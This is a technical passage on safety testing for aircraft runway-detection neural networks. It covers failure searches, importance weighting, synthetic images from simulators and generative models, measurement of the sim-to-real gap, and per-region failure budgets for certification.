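The difference can be large. Suppose half of all runs take place in the dark, where the network errs in 20 per cent of images, and half in bright light, where it makes no errors. The average error rate of 10 per cent would give a probability of 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000, for five errors in a row. Calculating the probability separately for dark and bright runs, then averaging, gives 0.5 × 0.2^5, or 16 in 100,000.

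Small errors can also add up until the aircraft fails. *Aero-VPA* (2026) trained a drone controller on about 5.5 million images to imitate an expert. On new images from the expert's flights, the controller's median error in the first commanded velocity was 0.02 metres per second, but in simulated flight it completed none of 60 missions. The expert's commands changed so slowly that repeating the last one was almost correct on recorded data, but a drone that does this never corrects its drift. The researchers changed the training to include situations the drone reached under its own control.

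Their first safety shield took over when it detected danger, but it was flying the drone in 10 of the 11 crashes in a pilot test. Most of those 10 crashes were into obstacles beside or behind the camera. A failure search for a runway detector should therefore include the monitor and the backup function that takes over when the monitor rejects an image.

Rasul and Yoon (2026), in *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes*, use the result of whole landings to improve a helipad detector. Their surrogate searches training settings instead of flight conditions. The two settings control how strongly the training process varies the size and the brightness of helipads in the images. For each pair of settings, the method works as follows:

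1. Retrain the detector with those settings.
2. Fly a fixed number of simulated landings from random positions and count the successes.
3. Update a Gaussian process that predicts the landing success rate for every pair of settings.
4. Choose the next pair by maximising μ + κ × σ, where μ is the predicted performance, σ its uncertainty and κ the weight given to unexplored settings.

The surrogate has to allow for chance because each success rate comes from a limited number of landings. If 8 of 10 landings succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is 44 to 97 per cent. Rasul and Yoon report better landing performance and narrower confidence intervals in their simulator. The method could complement a failure search, which would supply difficult conditions for the landings. Without those conditions, the method may choose settings that work well on average but fail in a rare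 condition.

Automatic search can also find failures that experienced teams miss. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) applied fuzzing, which feeds a system many varied and unexpected inputs, to the software that switches small drones between flight modes. The search found seven types of failure, only one of which the development team had found in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. These were faults in conventional software, so the result does not show how well fuzzing would work on a camera model. But a runway detector is also part of a larger system that changes modes, such as when it hands control back to the pilot because the detector has lost the runway.

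### Conditions the simulator cannot show

A search can test only the conditions that its simulator reproduces. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to show no rain until the rain setting reached about 25 per cent. A search over lower settings would have shown that light rain had no effect, but only because the images contained no rain. They therefore sampled rain only from 25 per cent upwards, which left light rain untested.

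The choice of parameters creates similar gaps. Moss and colleagues varied only glide slope and distance, so their search could not have found the afternoon shadow. Any search in a simulator that does not draw reflections would miss a low sun on a wet runway, even if it varied both sun elevation and surface state. Before starting a search, developers should change each parameter on its own and check that the image changes as expected. They should also ask pilots what is missing from the images.

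### Recovering a frequency with importance weights

Importance weights can turn the results of a search into a failure frequency if the developer knows how the search chose its tests. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in service and q(x) the probability that the search selects it. The estimated failure probability from n runs is

(1/n) × Σ_i (p(x_i) / q(x_i)) × F(x_i)

where F(x_i) is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it did not. The weight p/q is small for conditions that the search tests more often than they occur. The formula extends the earlier correction for groups of recorded approaches to a search in which every test can have its own weight.

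Suppose a difficult condition occurs in 1 of 1,000 approaches, but 500 of the 1,000 runs in a search use that condition. The detector fails in 100 of those 500 runs and in none of the ordinary ones. Each run in the difficult condition has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, or 2 failures in 10,000 approaches.

An ordinary run has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If just one of them had failed, it would have added 0.002 to the estimate and made it 11 times as large. Weights become unreliable when a few runs carry most of the total like this. A common check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would give roughly the same precision:

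(Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

Here w_i is the weight of run i. The effective sample size in the example is about 500, which is reasonable, but it can fall sharply with more parameters. Suppose each of the runway detector's ten parameters independently has a rare value in 5 per cent of approaches, and the search raises this to 50 per cent for every parameter. Approaches with no rare value make up 60 per cent of approaches in service but only 1 in 1,024 of the runs, so each of these runs has a weight of 613. The effective sample size of 10,000 runs is then about 26.

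The ideal search would select tests in proportion to p(x) × F(x), so that every test is a failure and all failures have the same weight. That would require knowing the failures in advance, so one of the three rules used by Moss and colleagues replaces F(x) with the surrogate's prediction. For a system that always gives the same result in the same conditions, they estimate the failure probability by applying the surrogate to the whole grid and weighting each point by p(x). The accuracy of this estimate depends on whether the surrogate predicts the failure region correctly.

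As with recorded approaches, weights cannot make up for conditions that had no chance of selection, and the formula treats any part of the ODD where q(x) is zero as free of failures. The same problem arises when an algorithm always picks the highest-scoring point, because the selection has no probability to put into the formula. Moss and colleagues therefore offer a version that draws points at random, with higher-scoring points more likely to be drawn.

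The calculated uncertainty may not reveal such a gap. For systems with random outcomes, they estimate the variance as

Σ_i w̄_i² × (F(x_i) − p̂)²

where w̄_i is each run's share of the total weight and p̂ the estimated failure probability. If the search finds no failures, both p̂ and the variance are zero, and the confidence interval has no width at all, however few runs there were. A developer can guard against this by reserving some runs for random sampling from the expected conditions and applying the rule of three to them. The resulting limit on the failure probability in the simulator holds even if the guided search missed a whole failure region.

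## Producing synthetic examples of rare cases

Coverage measures and failure searches produce lists of combinations to examine, but no real image exists for many of them. Developers can create the missing images by rendering them in a flight simulator or from satellite imagery, altering real photographs, or using a generative model.

| Method | Inputs | Source of the label | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
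| Flight simulator | Aircraft position, date, time and weather settings | Geometry | Artificial textures; weather effects that are missing or wrong |
| Satellite imagery on terrain | Aircraft position and runway coordinates | Geometry | Blurred or misplaced runways; little or no weather |
| Altered photographs | A labelled photograph and a formula for the effect | Copied from the original | Effects that ignore distance or light; labels for runways that are no longer visible |
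| Learned generator | Training images, plus a text prompt, mask or map | The mask or map, otherwise people | Objects that are moved, distorted or invented |

### Rendering in a flight simulator

A flight simulator stores an airport as three-dimensional shapes covered with textures. The developer enters the aircraft's position and attitude, a date and time, and the weather. The software places a virtual camera, works out how light reaches each surface, adds weather effects and draws the image. Because the runway's position is part of the scene, a program can calculate the label without an annotator.

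A simulator can also repeat an approach exactly, which no pilot can do. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator, built with the Unreal game engine, that keeps the aircraft's path fixed while changing the light, the weather or the runway's appearance. If a detector then gives a different answer, the changed condition must be the cause. The simulator can also make birds cross the view and hide part of the runway. It can create faults too, such as a map error made by shifting the stored runway coordinates without changing the picture.

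Models often behave differently on synthetic and real images of the same conditions, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. Chigot and colleagues describe two ways to reduce it when making the images. Developers can make the images as realistic as possible, or they can use domain randomisation, which varies textures and lighting so widely that a real photograph becomes just another variation.

Realism is hard to measure because real and simulated images seldom show the same scene. Zhu and colleagues compared 404 simulated images with 469 real ones from four types of airport (coastal, desert, mountain and urban). They used a pretrained network to convert each image into a list of numbers. A simulated image passed if it was closer to real images of its own type than to those of at least two of the other three types. In five selected runs of the comparison, 90 to 95 per cent of the simulated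 images passed, but half would pass if the four types were ranked at random. In four of the five runs, only 49 per cent of coastal images from the middle part of the approach passed, so the test provides almost no evidence that those images are realistic. The test also compares only scenery, so simulated fog could look quite unlike real fog without affecting the result.

### From parameter values to a labelled image

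Suppose a developer needs an image of a low sun, standing water and a steep approach, which occurred together on 1 in 24,000 approaches in the earlier calculation. The developer places the aircraft 3,000 metres from the threshold and 1 degree left of the centre line, on an approach angle of 4.8 degrees, with a pitch of −5 degrees and no roll. The sun is 4 degrees above the horizon, visibility is 15 kilometres and the rain has stopped. These choices set nine of the runway detector's ten ODD parameters. The tenth, contrast, depends on the others, so the developer measures it in the finished image.

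The angles determine where the camera goes. Bougacha and colleagues measure the approach angle from a point 305 metres beyond the threshold, so the camera's height above the runway is

tan 4.8° × 3,305 m = 278 m

and its distance from the centre line is tan 1° × 3,000 m = 52 m.

Setting the light takes more care. LARD 2.0 scenario files contain a date and time instead of a sun elevation, so the developer has to find a moment when the sun is low and ahead of the aircraft. When the sun is 4 degrees above the horizon, calm water reflects it towards the camera from a point 4 degrees below the horizon. That point is 278/tan 4°, or about 3,970 metres, ahead of the aircraft and 970 metres beyond the threshold. If the sun is exactly in line with the runway's heading, the reflection is straight ahead of the aircraft, on the grass 52 metres left of the centre line. The sun has to be about 0.8 degrees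 farther right for the reflection to fall on the centre line. A developer who specified only "low sun, standing water" could render hundreds of images in which the glare misses the runway.

The developer then renders the scene twice, once with a wet runway and once with a dry one. If the two images look the same, the simulator does not draw the reflection, and the developer needs a different simulator.

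The runway's corners come from geometry. The image is 1,024 pixels square with a 60-degree field of view, which gives a focal length f of 512/tan 30° = 887 pixels. Suppose a corner is X metres ahead of the camera, Y metres to its right and H metres below it, and the camera points θ degrees downwards. Then

s = X cos θ + H sin θ

h = H cos θ − X sin θ

u = 512 + f × Y/s

v = 512 + f × h/s

Here s is the corner's distance along the camera's axis and h is its distance below that axis. The corner appears in column u and row v, counted from the top left of the image. The table gives results for a level runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long, with the aircraft pointing along the runway's heading.

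| Corner | X (m) | Y (m) | Column u | Row v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near left | 3,000 | 29.9 | 520.8 | 516.4 |
| Near right | 3,000 | 74.9 | 534.0 | 516.4 |
| Far left | 6,000 | 29.9 | 516.4 | 475.6 |
| Far right | 6,000 | 74.9 | 523.1 | 475.6 |

The label for a detector is the box around these corners, about 18 pixels wide and 41 pixels high. If the aircraft also rolls or yaws, the calculation needs a full rotation matrix, as in the generator built by Ducoffe and colleagues.

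To check the label, the developer draws the four corners on the image and compares them with the runway shown there. If the simulator's ground is 10 metres lower than the runway database states, the near end of the runway appears about 3 pixels below its label. Someone also has to decide whether the runway is still visible, because the formulas give the same corners even when glare, fog or a hill hides the runway.

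### Rendering from satellite imagery

Virtual globes such as Google Earth drape satellite photographs over a model of the terrain. Developers supply a camera position, and the software renders the view from there. They calculate the label as they would for a simulator, but must obtain the runway's coordinates separately because the runway is only part of a photograph. The images show real airfields and their surroundings, but also any blurring or distortion in the satellite data.

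Ducoffe and colleagues used this method for the original LARD dataset in 2023. They marked the four corners of each runway once in Google Earth, and their generator calculated the labels for any number of views. They made 14,433 training images of 32 runways and 2,221 synthetic test images of 79 runways, and labelled 103 real images by hand. Generating more views of each runway would have taken little extra work, but the images would have been similar and a model might have learned those particular runways. Fewer views would have allowed fewer unusual positions. Chigot and colleagues report 1,800 real images in LARD, so the dataset has probably grown since 2023.

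Developers can also build a scene from ordinary photographs. For *FalconWing* (2025), a small indoor aircraft, researchers took about 2,000 photographs of the flying area and turned them into a three-dimensional scene by Gaussian splatting, which represents surfaces as many small, soft-edged patches of colour. The processing took about 15 minutes. The camera can then move through the scene, but the lighting is hard to change. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* that such scenes mix shape, lighting and texture, so a developer cannot alter one of them alone. For example, if a developer added a low sun to a runway photographed at noon, the noon shadows would remain.

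### LARD 2.0

Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same scenarios in three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). They started with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped those with poor satellite imagery, which left 260 airports with about 980 runways. All of the roughly 110,000 images are synthetic and show clear daylight.

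The dataset was planned to have 30 images per runway from each source, about 147,000 in all, but roughly a quarter were lost, mostly in quality control. In the rejected images, the camera was inside a hill, markings were missing, or the runway's surface rose and fell every few tens of metres. These faults may be more common in difficult terrain. If so, the finished dataset under-represents mountain approaches, which are also dangerous to fly for data collection.

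Each source places a runway in a slightly different position, and an error of a few metres can make a label unusable. Bougacha and colleagues therefore corrected the coordinates for each source separately:

1. They rendered each end of each runway from directly above.
2. They removed images in which the runway or its markings were unclear.
3. They labelled the striped threshold markings in 500 images by hand and trained a detector to find them in the rest. The bottom corners of the stripes give the runway's corners.
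4. They projected those corners from the image back to the ground to obtain coordinates for that source.

Rendering took 15 to 40 hours per source. Once the coordinates were correct, labelling all the images from a source took a few minutes.

#### Images from beyond the ODD's limits

For the first benchmark, Bougacha and colleagues labelled a runway "Extended ODD" if the aircraft was outside the normal limits of the operational design domain (ODD) but within twice those limits. They trained one detector only on runways inside the ODD and another on both those and the Extended ODD runways.

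| | Trained inside the ODD | Trained on both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, runways inside the ODD | 69.7 | 62.7 |
| Average precision, both groups | 65.0 | 69.4 |
| Extended runways found, out of 8,178 | 4,632 | 7,808 |

The second detector scores lower inside the ODD partly because the scoring counts every extended runway it reports as a false detection. On a third measure, which counts an extended runway as correct whenever that improves the score, the two detectors scored 68.8 and 69.8. A developer concerned about edge cases at the boundary would therefore probably choose the second. Rendering makes this kind of training easy because the developer can create examples on both sides of a limit.

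#### Mixing image sources

The second benchmark compared eleven detectors that differed only in their training images, which came from five sources. Five detectors were trained on one source each, five on four sources, and one on all five. The detector trained on all five had the best average result. Google Earth was the best single source. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the others. Detectors trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps did fairly well on each other's images, probably because both services place flat satellite photographs over the terrain.

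This is a problem for rare weather because only the two flight simulators can render bad weather, and detectors trained on images from one of them generalised worst. But the benchmark's test images are all synthetic too, so the result does not measure the sim-to-real gap. A detector that fails on another renderer's images may still work on photographs.

### Adding simulated night images to real daylight ones

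Chigot and colleagues tested their detector on real photographs. As described earlier, it did badly at night when trained on 1,000 real daylight images. They then rendered 10,000 images of 199 airports in the simulator X-Plane 12, first all in daylight, then half in daylight and half at night.

They combined the real and simulated images in three ways. The simplest was to draw training images at random from the combined set. Another was to use equal numbers of real and simulated images in each training step. The third also used equal numbers but added domain adaptation, which tries to make a model respond to synthetic and real images in the same way. Their method, a simplified version of an existing one called CARE, adds a term to the training cost:

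total cost = detection cost + λ × alignment cost

The alignment loss is the distance between the network's internal representations of a simulated runway and a real one, weighted by λ, here 0.1. Training therefore pushes the network to represent both runways similarly. Because all the real images were taken by day, it also pushes the representations of simulated night runways towards those of real daytime ones.

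The table shows average precision on 200 real day images and 200 real night images from eight airports absent from the training data.

| Training images | Day score, simulated day only | Day score, simulated day and night | Night score, simulated day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated only | 59.0 | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, drawn at random | 65.3 | 66.8 | 43.4 |
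| Both, in equal numbers | 64.0 | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Both, in equal numbers, with alignment | 63.7 | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Adding simulated images raised the night score by about 28 points. This is strong evidence that rendering can help with a condition missing from the real data, though even the best detector scored 24 points lower by night than by day. The detector trained only on X-Plane images did as well by day as the one trained on real images, which suggests that X-Plane images are more useful than LARD 2.0's benchmark implies. Chigot and colleagues suggest that the detector's daytime result may be because it was pre-trained on real photographs of other objects.

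Chigot and colleagues do not report how detectors trained only on simulated day images performed at night, so some of the 28 points could come from the large number of extra airports instead of the simulated darkness. A developer deciding whether to render a rare condition needs that result.

There is little evidence that the alignment term helps. It beat random mixing by 0.4 points at night and 0.7 by day, on images from only eight airports, and did worse when all the simulated images showed daytime scenes. Random mixing is simpler and gave almost all of the benefit.

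### Altering real images

Developers can also add the difficult condition to a real photograph, which keeps the real runway, camera and surroundings. The label stays the same as long as the change does not move anything in the picture.

Fog has a simple standard formula:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = 0.05^(d/V)

Here J is a pixel's original brightness, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains. Suppose the runway has a brightness of 0.3 and the grass beside it 0.2, and both are 3 kilometres away in 6 kilometres of visibility. Fog of brightness 0.8 changes these values to 0.69 and 0.67. The contrast between the runway and the grass falls from 0.2 to 0.017, far below the limit of 0.05 in the runway detector's ODD. The altered image is therefore outside the ODD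 even though its visibility is within the permitted range, so a developer has to recalculate the other parameters after adding an effect.

The formula needs the distance to every pixel, which a single photograph does not contain. A developer who knows the aircraft's position can calculate it for flat ground but not for trees and buildings. The formula also uses a single visibility for the whole scene, although real fog is uneven. *GenHaze* (2025) argues that haze made from physical formulas fails to reproduce the complexity of real haze, and uses a diffusion model instead.

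Other effects cover part of the image. *IG-Diff* (2026), a method for restoring photographs taken at night in bad weather, gives this formula for snow:

I = (1 − M) × C + M × S

C is the clear image, S is the appearance of the snowflakes, and M is a mask that sets how much of each pixel they cover. The same formula could simulate dirt on a lens, but it cannot make a summer airfield look wintry, because it adds falling snow without covering the ground.

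Night and rain are harder to synthesize. *FlyAwareV2* (2025), which presents a set of drone images, found almost no real photographs taken in bad weather, so it altered clear ones. It concluded that no formula could reproduce rain or night, because both depend on the light sources, reflections and materials in the particular scene. A realistic night image needs lit street lamps, headlights and windows. Darkening a daytime photograph of a runway would leave off the lights that outline it at night. FlyAwareV2's night test images are altered daytime photographs, so a good score on them does not show that a model works in real darkness.

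Sensor faults are the easiest to add because they arise in the camera, so a developer needs no information about the scene. With simple arithmetic, the developer can blur an image, add noise or switch off a row of pixels. They can also simulate overexposure by raising every brightness value and capping the results at the maximum. Recovering a normal exposure from an overexposed photograph is impossible because the photograph lacks the detail that a darker exposure would have recorded.

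### Generating images with learned models

Two kinds of learned model are common: generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion model is trained to restore real images that have been partly destroyed with noise, according to *How to use score-based diffusion in earth system science* (2025). It can then turn pure noise into a new image that resembles the training set. A text prompt, an outline or a map of distances can guide the result.

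The input that guides the generator can also serve as the label. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) uses a GAN to turn a simulator's map, in which each colour stands for a type of object, into a realistic image. If the GAN follows the map, the map can label the image. When a diffusion model receives only a text prompt, someone has to look at the image to find exactly where the runway is.

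#### Aircraft in the sky

In *Bootstrapping Corner Cases*, Lyhs, Hinneburg and colleagues (2025) used a GAN, Pix2Pix, and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, to add aircraft to real photographs of the sky. They cut a small patch from the photograph, had the model draw an aircraft in it and put the patch back. Pix2Pix filled the outline it received, so the box around that outline was an accurate label. Stable Diffusion, which they did not train further, produced more realistic aircraft but did not fill the space provided, so the box could be much larger than the aircraft.

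They therefore made about 7,000 images with Pix2Pix and tested them on a detector trained only on real images. Recall is the share of aircraft that the detector found, and precision is the share of its detections that were correct.

| | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 70.1 | 32.9 |
| Recall | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| Precision | 86.6% | 54.2% |

The detector found the generated aircraft at least as often as real ones but confused their types more often. Lyhs and colleagues think the aircraft's abstract textures caused the confusion. The images may therefore be more useful for training a detector to find aircraft than to identify their type. The researchers chose the aircraft to match the mix in the GAN's training data, so only 46 images show the "very small airplane" class. Distant aircraft, which a collision-avoidance system needs to find early, remained rare.

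#### Weather on the approach

In *Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing*, Pal, Singh and colleagues (2024) generated landing images with rain, fog and snow. The Honeywell team wanted pairs of clear and degraded images to train a second network, which would remove the weather from a pilot's display. They simulated landings at Atlanta in the Prepar3D flight simulator, then gave a diffusion model an outline and a distance map of each scene and a prompt such as "heavy fog".

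Without further training, the diffusion model placed buildings right beside the runway, drew several lines along it and added lights to its markings. Training it on simulated bad-weather landings corrected much of this. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike, fell from 12.1 to 8.5.

This check has two weaknesses. The weather images used to train the model came from Prepar3D, so a low FID on that dataset mainly shows that the model had learned the simulator's version of fog. FID also measures how images look, not whether their labels are accurate, a point that *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) makes about such scores for satellite images. If every runway were 20 pixels away from its label, the FID would be the same. Pal and colleagues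 also added weather to one real photograph, of an airport in Belo Horizonte, and judged that the runway's structure had survived, but one photograph is too few to show how often the model moves a runway.

#### Obstacles and closer checking

Researchers in neighbouring fields have checked their images more thoroughly. *RailGen* (2026) generates images of small objects on railway tracks, a problem similar to debris on a runway. People labelled its 1,318 generated images by hand, and a language model scored each one for the realism of the scene and the plausibility of the object. The detector worked best with 400 generated images added to 398 real ones, rather than with all the available images. This is consistent with the Kathmandu study, which observed that synthetic data mostly help when real data are scarce and can do harm when they differ too much from the real data.

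Panev and colleagues generated 5,453 overhead images to test vehicle detectors. The images did not always match their prompts, so the researchers used a second model to record what each image showed. Several models then proposed boxes around the vehicles, and people accepted or rejected each box. Checking a box takes about 1 second, compared with 26 seconds to draw one. Checking only removes wrong boxes, so a vehicle that every model missed would stay unlabelled.

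One study used generated images to decide which real data to collect. The detectors did worst on generated urban and industrial scenes, and had similar weaknesses on real images. Adding a few thousand real images of these scene types to the training data improved average precision by up to 13 per cent. A runway developer could do the same by generating images of many conditions cheaply and planning flights only for those in which the detector performs poorly. The generated images would not have to be perfect, because the real recordings would reveal any condition wrongly flagged as difficult.

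The check has to be repeated for new places. For example, a generator that produces convincing images of snow at Oslo may still need checking for Denver. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026), which generates satellite images of aircraft, reports that its results depend on prompt wording and that a new region could introduce background errors into the images.

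### Conditions that nobody modelled

Each method can draw only on what people have already built into it or trained it on. A renderer can vary only what its makers modelled. The driving simulator CARLA, for instance, cannot produce snow, so *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) replays the same CARLA scene in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness, and relies on a diffusion model for snow. This works because the diffusion model was trained on other images that show snow.

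A learned generator, like the detector it is supposed to help, is weak on rare conditions because they have little influence on its training. For example, sunsets were uncommon in the training data of the GAN used by Lyhs and colleagues, and against an orange sky the GAN drew patches whose colour visibly differed from the surroundings. Large commercial generators were trained on far more pictures than any aviation company owns, which probably helps with common weather but is less likely to help with a runway closed for repairs and seen from 2 kilometres away at dusk.

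The best reply to this objection is that most rare cases are new combinations of familiar parts. For example, low sun and standing water are both familiar, even if nobody has photographed them together from a steep approach. A developer has to model only 50 parameter values to render any of the runway detector's 9,765,625 combinations. The simulated night images also support this reply, since they improved detection at airports that were not in the detector's training data.

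For combinations that involve light and geometry, a renderer is a safer choice than a learned generator, provided that a developer has checked that it models the effect. A renderer that calculates reflections will place the glare from a low sun on a wet runway correctly, even if its makers never considered that case, because it computes the glare from the positions of the sun, the water and the camera. A learned generator may have been trained on images of wet runways and images of low suns, but none that show both. It could then draw both convincingly and leave out the reflection that makes the case difficult.

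Combining parameters cannot produce a condition that none of them describes. The runway detector's parameters do not describe runway markings, so no combination of them contains a closed runway. Someone has to notice such a condition, perhaps in an incident report or a recording from service, before a developer can render it. After one report of a flooded field that looked like a runway, for example, a developer could add flooded fields to the scene and render them at 260 airports, under every sun elevation in the ODD.

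## What rare-case tests can prove in a safety assessment

A developer may be able to render thousands of test images of a rare condition. But a safety assessment needs the failure rate in the real condition, so these images are useful evidence only if the detector succeeds and fails on them as it would on photographs. Even with photographs, the number of examples limits how low a failure rate a test can demonstrate.

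### Training images and test images

Synthetic images can help in training even if they look unrealistic. When Chigot and colleagues added simulated images that included night scenes, their detector's average precision on real night photographs rose from 15.2 to about 43. They did not have to prove that the simulated darkness was realistic, because they tested the detector on real photographs. A developer who tests on simulated images has no such check, so a detector could pass a test in which the glare is too weak and then miss the runway on a real approach.

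Chigot and colleagues report scores only on real images, so their results do not show whether a simulated night test would have predicted the score of 43. Their detector might have scored 70 on new night images from the same simulator, and a developer without real night photographs would have had only that score.

EASA also treats the two uses differently. If a dataset is incomplete or unrepresentative, developers may add synthetic data, for example from models, digital twins or virtual sensors. Test data should "ideally" be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at or beyond the limit of the flight envelope. The only exception so far is for networks that imitate an existing high-fidelity computer model, which developers may test entirely on that model's output, and this does not cover runway detectors. EASA's data objectives set neither a minimum share of real images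 nor a maximum sim-to-real gap. In them, EASA does tell applicants to look for errors caused by using different cameras in design and operation or by relying on a single data source, and both can arise with a simulator.

### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

#### Paired images

The most direct way to measure the gap is to compare real and synthetic images of the same approach. The developer records the aircraft's position and attitude, the time and the weather, then renders the same views and runs the detector on both sets of images. The scenario format that Bougacha and colleagues built for LARD 2.0 accepts positions from outside sources, so it could describe a recorded flight.

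The table shows invented results for 200 pairs, each from a different approach.

| | Runway found in rendered image | Runway missed in rendered image |
|---|---|---|
| Runway found in photograph | 191 | 1 |
| Runway missed in photograph | 5 | 3 |

The detector missed the runway in 4 per cent of the photographs and 2 per cent of the rendered images. The rendered images predicted only three of the eight real failures.

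A developer can use the pairs to correct a larger synthetic test, a method that survey statisticians call difference estimation:

estimated real failure rate = synthetic failure rate + average difference in the pairs

If the detector also misses the runway in 2 per cent of 10,000 further rendered images, the estimate is 2 + 2 = 4 per cent. Its standard error is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the 200 photographs alone. The extra images reduce the uncertainty only slightly because most of it comes from the small number of pairs.

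The pairs also limit what a perfect synthetic score can prove. When the detector fails on a photograph, it either fails on the rendered version too or fails only on the photograph, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(failure on rendered image) + P(failure only on photograph)

Rendering more images can reduce the uncertainty in the first term, but only pairs can provide evidence about the second. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the second term is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 pairs with no such failure. A test on photographs alone would need the same number.

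Synthetic images therefore reduce the number of real images needed only if the developer assumes that a gap between the two measured in common conditions also applies in rare ones. This is plausible for camera noise, which is in every image, but less so for a low sun on a wet runway. A developer could compare real and rendered images of a low sun over a dry runway, and of a wet runway under cloud, without testing how the simulator draws the sun's reflection on a wet surface.

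#### Error distributions

Without pairs, a developer can compare the detector's errors on separate sets of real and synthetic images. One option is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which EASA lists among the methods for checking whether data are representative. It measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_real(e) − F_syn(e)|

Here F(e) is the share of approaches with an error of at most e, and the maximum is over all values of e. With 200 approaches in each set, D must exceed about 0.136 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

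This test can miss the errors that matter most. Suppose the position error exceeds 30 metres on 10 per cent of real approaches and 2 per cent of synthetic ones, and the distributions are otherwise similar. D is then about 0.08, so the test finds no significant difference, although large errors are five times as common on real approaches. Comparing the counts of large errors, 20 in 200 against 4 in 200, would detect the difference.

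#### Distances between internal features

Developers can also compare a network's internal activations for real and synthetic images. This requires no labels, but similar activations do not guarantee similar results.

de Frutos Carro, Cerdán Villalonga and Barrientos Cruz (2024), in *Validating Synthetic Data for Perception in Autonomous Airport Navigation Tasks*, compared 1,645 real images, mostly taken from cockpit video during taxiing, with 1,645 images captured by hand in Microsoft Flight Simulator 2020. They labelled seven kinds of object, including taxiway lines, signs, aircraft, people and ground vehicles. The two sets had almost the same number of labels, 6,233 and 6,252. The researchers converted each image into a list of features and compressed the lists into a three-dimensional plot, from which they judged the two sets to be similar.

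They then trained seven detectors, one on real images, one on synthetic images and five on mixtures, and tested each on both kinds of image. The detectors trained on only one kind did well on that kind and worse on the other, so there was a gap between the two kinds despite their similarity in the plot. Results were consistent for ground markings, aircraft and people, worse for upright signs, and worst for ground vehicles. A single overall distance between the two sets would have hidden these differences between objects.

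Adding 411 synthetic images to the 1,645 real ones gave better results on real images than training on real images alone. This supports using the simulator for training. de Frutos Carro and colleagues also conclude that it is suitable for validating detectors in situations that are hard to reproduce, but their evidence is weaker. They did not pair the real and synthetic images, and they left night scenes for future work. They also split the images at random, so similar frames from one video may be in both the training and test data. They reserved 10 per cent of the images, about 165 of each kind, for testing. Even a perfect score on 165 independent images would leave a possible failure rate of 1.8 per cent.

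An easier first check is to compare views of the same scene from different image sources, which LARD 2.0 makes possible. If a detector finds the runway in one source but misses it in another, at least one source wrongly predicts whether the detector would find it in a real photograph taken from that position. Matching results are weaker evidence, because every source might omit the same detail, such as a reflection.

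### A failure budget for each region

A safety assessment has to combine results from different conditions. The earlier weighting formula for recorded approaches does this, provided that the developer divides the approaches in service into regions that do not overlap and together include every approach:

P(failure) = Σ_r π_r × p_r

where π_r is the share of approaches in region r and p_r is the failure rate within it. The assessment can also start from a permitted total and give each region a budget B_r. The permitted failure rate within the region is then B_r/π_r.

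For example, if the combination of low sun, standing water and a steep approach occurs once in 24,000 approaches and has a budget of 1 failure in 10 million approaches, the permitted failure rate within that combination is 24,000/10,000,000 = 0.0024, or about 1 in 417. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 1,250 independent approaches without a failure. At the earlier rate of three approaches per session, the test would need about 417 mornings or evenings with standing water.

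The number grows quickly if many regions share the budget. The next table compares testing one region with testing 1,000 equally rare regions, either separately or as a group.

| | One region | 1,000 regions, tested separately | 1,000 regions, tested as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approaches | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 24,000 each | 1 in 24 together |
| Failure budget | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion each | 1 in 10 million together |
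| Permitted failure rate | 0.0024 | 0.0000024 | 0.0000024 |
| Failure-free examples in total | 1,250 | 1.25 billion | 1.25 million |

Testing the regions separately takes so many tests because it allows for all 1,000 failing at their permitted limit at once. The group test limits only their combined failure rate, which is what the total budget requires. It would still expose a serious weakness in one region. If the detector always failed there, the test would produce about 1,250 failures.

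The group test works only if the regions appear in the same proportions as in service. It also provides only about 1,250 examples per region, enough to show that each region's failure rate is below 0.0024. That may be acceptable for the fleet as a whole, but a region that an authority considers especially dangerous may need its own test.

The regions also have to include every approach. If they leave out 1 approach in a million and the detector always fails on those approaches, this adds 1 failure per million approaches, ten times the example budget. Overlaps between regions are less serious because they count some failures twice, which makes the calculated total too high.

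### Errors in the frequencies

A test measures the failure rate p_r but not the frequency π_r, so an error in π_r can go unnoticed. If the three conditions are not independent and coincide ten times as often as assumed, a failure rate of 0.0024 adds 1 failure per million approaches, again ten times the budget.

Frequencies taken from records are uncertain too. If the combination appears 10 times in 240,000 recorded approaches, the best estimate is 1 in 24,000. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 17 occurrences, or 1 in 14,150. Using that limit lowers the permitted failure rate to 0.0014 and raises the required number of examples from 1,250 to about 2,120. Each limit has 95 per cent confidence, but both together are guaranteed to hold with only 90 per cent confidence.

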